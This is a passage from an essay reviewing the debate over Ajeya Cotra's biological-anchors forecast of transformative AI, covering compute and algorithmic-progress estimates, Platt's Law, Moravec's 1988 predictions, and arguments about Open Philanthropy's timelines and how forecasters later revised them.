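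The effect on the date is easy to work out. Alexander puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude, so at a constant rate:

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times a year, which gives 2042 and 2032 counting from 2020. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she has growth slow down. After 2025 she has spending double only every two years, which lowers total growth to about 2.5 times a year. Around 2042 spending reaches 1% of GDP, and growth falls to about 1.8 times a year. At those rates, twelve orders of magnitude take until about 2052, which is her median.

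Growth of 10.7 times a year won't last either. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast posted on LessWrong, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops growing in 2029 but algorithms still improve threefold each year and chips by about a third, the date slips only to 2033 or 2034. If algorithmic progress also falls back to 30% a year, it slips to about 2040. The date therefore depends heavily on whether new ideas keep improving algorithms as quickly once computing power grows more slowly.

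*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in the training of two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation it took to develop each. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. This supports Shulman's view that ideas depend on hardware, although Barnett doubts that capping computation would be enough on its own to hold back innovation.

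Newer estimates of algorithmic progress mostly agree with Epoch's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates, with halving times of six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher figure of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It counts improvements made after the main training run, and it measures how little computation later developers need to match a level of capability already reached. A critic objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Cotra's halving time of two to three years is far too long by any of these estimates.

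Figures for training runs in 2026 are harder to find than figures for chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total computing capacity of Broadcom's AI chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Companies also use these chips to run finished models, so the increase shows only that the supply of computation is still growing quickly.

### Whether better inputs rescue the method

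Alexander concluded that Cotra's model had the right structure but one very wrong input. He thought that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. He reported that Crox used Epoch's numbers in Davidson's model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030.

Crox's calculation supports this less well than it seems to. Epoch's growth rates alone moved Davidson's date from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He admitted that this was hard to ground in data. So about half the correction came from faster growth, and the rest came from replacing the training requirement, which the anchors are meant to estimate.

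The LessWrong rejoinder to Alexander argues that the method itself is flawed. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, and five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of five. If one guess has no connection with reality, the answer doesn't either, and averaging several anchors won't help if the same faulty reasoning produced them all. The rejoinder's example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms do more than 90% of the computing.

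This is a reasonable worry about the anchors, but it doesn't explain why the forecast was late. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress didn't depend on worms. Algorithmic progress can be measured, and she extrapolated it from a poorly chosen task. Alexander also found that the model's dates barely change if you keep only the brain-sized network with a medium horizon.

The rejoinder is more convincing on paradigms. Alexander thought no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred by 2026. The closest was the arrival in 2024 of models that use extra computation to reason before they answer, which he considered too small a change to invalidate Cotra's model. According to the rejoinder, these reasoning models explain much of the recent speed-up. GPT-5 used perhaps two and a half times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about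 a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the progress came from something other than the larger training runs in Cotra's model.

According to one reply to the rejoinder, reasoning models had brought about two years of progress almost for free, but developers probably could not make many more gains this way. A developer pays for training only once, whereas adding computation to each answer soon makes it more expensive than hiring a person. The new models are also still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, far from the "route that you don't know how to take" in Yudkowsky's essay. He was right that developers would find something the forecast did not account for, but it changed much less than he had led readers to expect.

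Alexander checks the corrected model by comparing its date of 2030 with what informed people now believe. The two match, but this only shows that one forecast agrees with others. Five years of data have tested the model's estimate of how fast effective compute grows, but its estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires can't be checked until someone builds it.

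## Past forecasts and who should change their mind

Much of Yudkowsky's case rests on the record of earlier forecasts like Cotra's. He argued that people had been using estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when strong AI would arrive since at least 1988, and that the method had never worked. Anyone who accepts that can dismiss her report without looking at its inputs, so it matters whether the record is as bad as he claimed.

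### Platt's Law

Under Platt's Law, which Yudkowsky credits to the writer Charles Platt, a forecast made in year Y gives the date

F = Y + 30

In the dialogue, "OpenPhil" admits that its 2020 report has a median of 2050. Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which adjustable inputs let the model produce the "psychologically overdetermined" figure so exactly. Kokotajlo, who thought the law might be a major point of disagreement, spelled out the accusation behind the joke, which is that Cotra's model has enough uncertain inputs to produce a wide range of dates, so a forecaster's sense of what sounds reasonable may be determining the answer.

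Alexander had a similar worry in *Biological Anchors*, that forecasts might agree because forecasters were drawn to the same comfortable number, though they might also be converging on the truth. Cotra's anchors are up to seventeen orders of magnitude apart, yet four of the six give dates within twenty years of 2050. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, and a survey of 352 AI experts had given 2062.

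Karnofsky denied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the match was so exact. His own median was forty years away, and several people he knew had read the report and arrived at fifteen years or less. He also doubted that past forecasts follow Platt's law. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, had plotted the law against old predictions collected by the research group AI Impacts, and thought it held up well for a half-joking rule. Karnofsky replied that a line properly fitted to the predictions would look different.

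Barnett then fitted a line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. For a forecast made in 2020, the line gave a date more than thirty years away, as Karnofsky had expected. But squaring the errors gives great weight to a few very distant forecasts. When Barnett dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cut-off he called arbitrary, the fit to Platt's Law improved and the median forecast was 25 years away. Alexander could not decide what to make of this. The typical predicted date has moved later by about a year per year since 1960, but this isn't obvious if you start from 1980.

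adamShimi, who otherwise took Yudkowsky's side, thought the law was about the least important thing in the essay. Platt's name appears six times in 20,000 words, and Yudkowsky has "OpenPhil" protest at the jab. If nobody had ever predicted AI in thirty years, the argument that brains and computers use computation differently would be just as good or bad as before. That seems right. The law can make you suspicious of an estimate, but it can't tell you which input is wrong.

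Karnofsky also answered a weaker version of the charge, that Cotra had forecast the same "few decades" as everyone before her. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, he argued, then "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades. This is a little circular, since he was judging old forecasts by a date he only expected. But it works as a reply to Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky expected AI even sooner.

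### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Yudkowsky's main example of a failed forecast comes from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second, calculated when a supercomputer would reach it, and predicted AGI for about 2010. Alexander says the hardware arrived in 2008, almost exactly on schedule, but AGI did not.

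Christiano thought this was an uncharitable misreading. In the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he quoted what he took to be its source, a sentence about when computers of the necessary power would be available and at what price. From the surrounding text, he judged that Moravec expected transformative effects somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Other commenters found more passages from the book:

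| What Moravec expected | Date |
|---|---|
| A $10 million supercomputer with human-like power | before 2010 |
| A $1,000 personal computer with the same power | by 2030 |
| "Human equivalence in 40 years" | 2028 |
| A robot co-worker with astonishing reasoning and roughly human perception and movement | about 2038 |

One commenter took the third line to mean intelligent machines, while Kokotajlo, who skimmed the book, thought it was about the power of a personal computer. Either way, the only thing Moravec dates to 2010 in these passages is a machine. The essayist Gwern Branwen said Moravec treated computing power as a prerequisite, with serious research starting only once it was cheap. Branwen was describing Moravec's later work, and Yudkowsky replied that by 1998 Moravec might have revised a forecast that was starting to look bad. But the dates in the table come from the 1988 book, so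 they support Christiano's reading, or an even later one.

Karnofsky defended Moravec without settling what Moravec had predicted. He found even a prediction of 2010 to 2020 impressive, since it was made decades ahead, when nobody knew how to build the technology and most people thought it was nowhere close. He thought that if Yudkowsky's expectations turned out to be right, Moravec's accuracy would be a reason to take the method more seriously.

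How accurate Moravec's forecast looks in 2026 depends almost entirely on how it is read. If he was forecasting AGI by 2010, he was at least sixteen years too early, though he was looking only twenty-two years ahead. If he was forecasting it for 2028 to 2038, he was close to what well-informed people now expect. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Kokotajlo, a member of the forecasting group AI Futures, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder, as he defines it, is an AI so useful that a leading developer would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. AI Futures shortened its timelines slightly again later in the year.

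But an automated coder is narrower than Moravec's robot, and Moravec could turn out to be right about the date partly for the wrong reasons. He compared computers' processing power with the amount needed to run a brain, and left out the much larger amount needed to train one.

### Compared with what?

Christiano complained more generally that anyone who says a forecasting method has historically failed should name another method and compare the two, because predicting technology decades ahead is hard for everyone. As far as he could tell, forecasts resembling Cotra's had done relatively well. He said evidence about which methods had worked better, or about what people were predicting at the time, could easily change his mind.

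Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, didn't think critics had to offer a replacement for the method they criticized. He had talked to a number of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in prediction contests, and found that they do complicated things they can't easily explain. They could still usefully tell him that a method was bad, but often the best alternative they could offer was advice to watch certain factors and build a model of them. Habryka thought Yudkowsky's essay offered at least that much.

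Christiano accepted that you can believe something else is better without being able to say precisely what it is. His objection was to the words "the trick that never works", which are a claim about a track record. He added that Moravec's view looked more reasonable in hindsight than Yudkowsky's own views of ten years later. (The essay does include a nineteen-year-old Yudkowsky, whose guess "OpenPhil" also calls far too low.)

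Habryka's point holds for Yudkowsky's theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on how anyone's forecasts turned out, but not for the claim in his essay's title. To support that claim, Yudkowsky needed to list past forecasts made by different methods and compare their accuracy. His essay mostly discusses a few famous forecasts that used the same method.

### Humbali

The other half of the dispute is about how someone with a different forecast should respond to Cotra's. Humbali, the character who wants Yudkowsky to move towards Open Philanthropy's dates, argues that someone who might be wrong should be less certain, and that being less certain means having a later median. Yudkowsky rejects the last step and leaves finding the error as an exercise for readers.

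Admitting that your AGI forecast may be wrong can move it later or earlier, depending on how you think it might be wrong. Suppose you spread your probability evenly over the next 30 years, so that your median is 15 years away, and then admit a 50% chance that your reasoning is bad. If bad reasoning means that AGI is equally likely at any time in the next 100 years, your new median is about 23 years away. If it means that you have overlooked a shortcut and AGI is equally likely at any time in the next 10 years, your median drops to 7.5 years.

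Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, gave a similar answer in the comments. He argued that someone who may have missed the right hypothesis should ask what the missed ones probably have in common, and that someone who may have miscalculated should move back towards what they believed before the calculation. He saw no reason for that earlier belief to be the most spread-out distribution available.

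This addresses Humbali's arithmetic but not the ordinary case for deferring to people who have studied a question. Aryeh Englander, another commenter, wrote that when he first read the essay, he thought it unlikely that so many careful people were making stupid mistakes, and more likely that Yudkowsky was misdescribing them. Eli Tyre replied that it is much more helpful to examine the arguments than to guess who makes mistakes. Englander asked why he should expect to judge those arguments better than Yudkowsky and his opponents, who had all read them and still disagreed. That is a fair question for a reader without technical knowledge, but it doesn't help Humbali much, because the experts Englander would defer to include Yudkowsky.

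### Whom the report was for

Karnofsky largely conceded this point. He wrote that if you expect AI soon "for reasons unrelated to biological anchors", the report offers no positive argument for changing your mind. His own case against short timelines was that there were no strong arguments for them and that anyone making so large a claim bears the burden of proof. He suspected that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who already expected AI within decades and kept asking him to move his dates later. Karnofsky was thinking of people who had never taken the idea seriously, and he saw the report as a reason for them to start.

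The report lengthened his own timelines, because it convinced him that some biological arguments for early AI were weaker than he had thought. He guessed that it had shortened other people's timelines.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who comments as davidad, thought the report was most useful to readers who didn't expect transformative AI before 2100. He even saw an advantage in a median that obeys Platt's Law, because a respectable date lets such readers take the report seriously. Some of them will then give less weight to the larger anchors and arrive at an earlier date.

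Making estimates more conservative because of the burden of proof is harder to defend. Karnofsky said that he tended to do this, and Cotra to a lesser extent. A commenter under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* pointed out that when you are deciding what to do, the burden falls on those who would wait. Preparing too early does little harm compared with waiting too long, which may leave no time to prepare. Karnofsky published a median of about 2060 while also planning for much earlier dates, so people who saw only the published number could easily misjudge how urgent he thought the problem was.

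Yudkowsky, through a character in his essay, warns that readers overwhelmed by the report's many different estimates will probably trust it more, whatever its caveats. Karnofsky called the essay's picture of a "Very Serious" report misleading. The report was still a draft in several Google Docs, and nobody had pushed for it to be treated as more than that.

That answers a charge of self-promotion, but readers can defer even to a Google Doc. Jacob Cannell, who agreed with much of the criticism of the essay, noted that anyone could put their own numbers into Cotra's model, but most people would just look at the default median.

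### The argument over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

Four years later, Yudkowsky returned to the report's influence in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), where he set out what he had been telling people privately. He believed that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists at Oxford (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources) expected AGI in thirty years or more and put the chance that it would end in ruin below 10%. He thought these beliefs had controlled funding, and he asked insiders for evidence that he was wrong. He wanted cases in which people with shorter timelines or greater fears had decided where substantial money went, and would not count mere tolerance of dissent.

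The part of the charge about Oxford held up poorly. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, reported a 2017 exercise in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute plotted their timelines without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with 2034 in the middle.

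The answers about Open Philanthropy were more mixed. One researcher whose lab it had funded agreed that "about thirty years" and "about 10%" were fair summaries of its views around 2020. But he thought these views had made little difference to technical grants, since almost everyone prefers to work on scenarios where AI comes early and more can be done about it. He also remembered a staff member refusing to tell him what they believed, so that grantees would not copy it. He conceded that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, mostly because of its reputation for good thinking, and added that many rationalists defer to Yudkowsky in the same way.

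Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, had better documentary evidence. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%, and that he would not have made AI such a high priority without this belief. Shlegeris had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at AI that would arrive earlier and be more dangerous than the foundation's median views implied.

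Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He replied that researchers know what their funders want to hear, and gave the example of a group of superforecasters who had greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. This was a poor example, because Cotra's report had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, whereas the superforecasters, asked in 2022, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have predicted faster progress. Yudkowsky accepted that he should think it somewhat more likely that they had just made an honest mistake.

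The thirty-year median was real, but there is little evidence that it determined the foundation's funding. Most of the people who said it didn't were insiders or grantees with reasons to defend the foundation, though Karnofsky's 2016 statement was public long before anyone needed it as a defence.

### How the dates have moved

Karnofsky also replied under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He now puts the chance of transformative AI above 50% by "2031 or so", and he accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He said Kokotajlo had been more correct in an earlier exchange between them. But he knew of very few people who had made equally specific and more accurate predictions at the time, and he didn't think a poor forecast proves that the decisions were poor. A 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had been enough for him to act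 urgently, and between 2016 and 2022 he had spent much time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed him.

Cotra changed her mind sooner, moving her median in 2022 from about 2050 to about 2040 and giving a 35% chance by 2036. She now works at METR, which tests what frontier models can do. In early 2026 she wrote that she had underestimated the progress of software agents in predictions made only a month earlier, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*.

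One commenter under Yudkowsky's post had shifted less than others, still had a median of about 2045 for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, and thought 2050 remained reasonable. Another tried to score Yudkowsky, using his half-serious even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and a similar remark from 2022. This commenter calculated that Yudkowsky's forecast beats Cotra's if AI capable of replacing humanity arrives before 2037, and loses if it arrives later. Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly been saying "I don't know", which he thought better than saying a lot of wrong things.

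Kokotajlo is the clearest example of someone the report moved in the direction Yudkowsky wanted. He replaced each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with one he found more plausible and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050, he didn't just admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to say exactly how much.

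Platt's Law no longer fits the forecasters Yudkowsky applied it to. Cotra's median went from thirty years away in 2020 to eighteen in 2022. Karnofsky's went from about thirty-nine years away in 2021 to no more than about six at the end of 2025.
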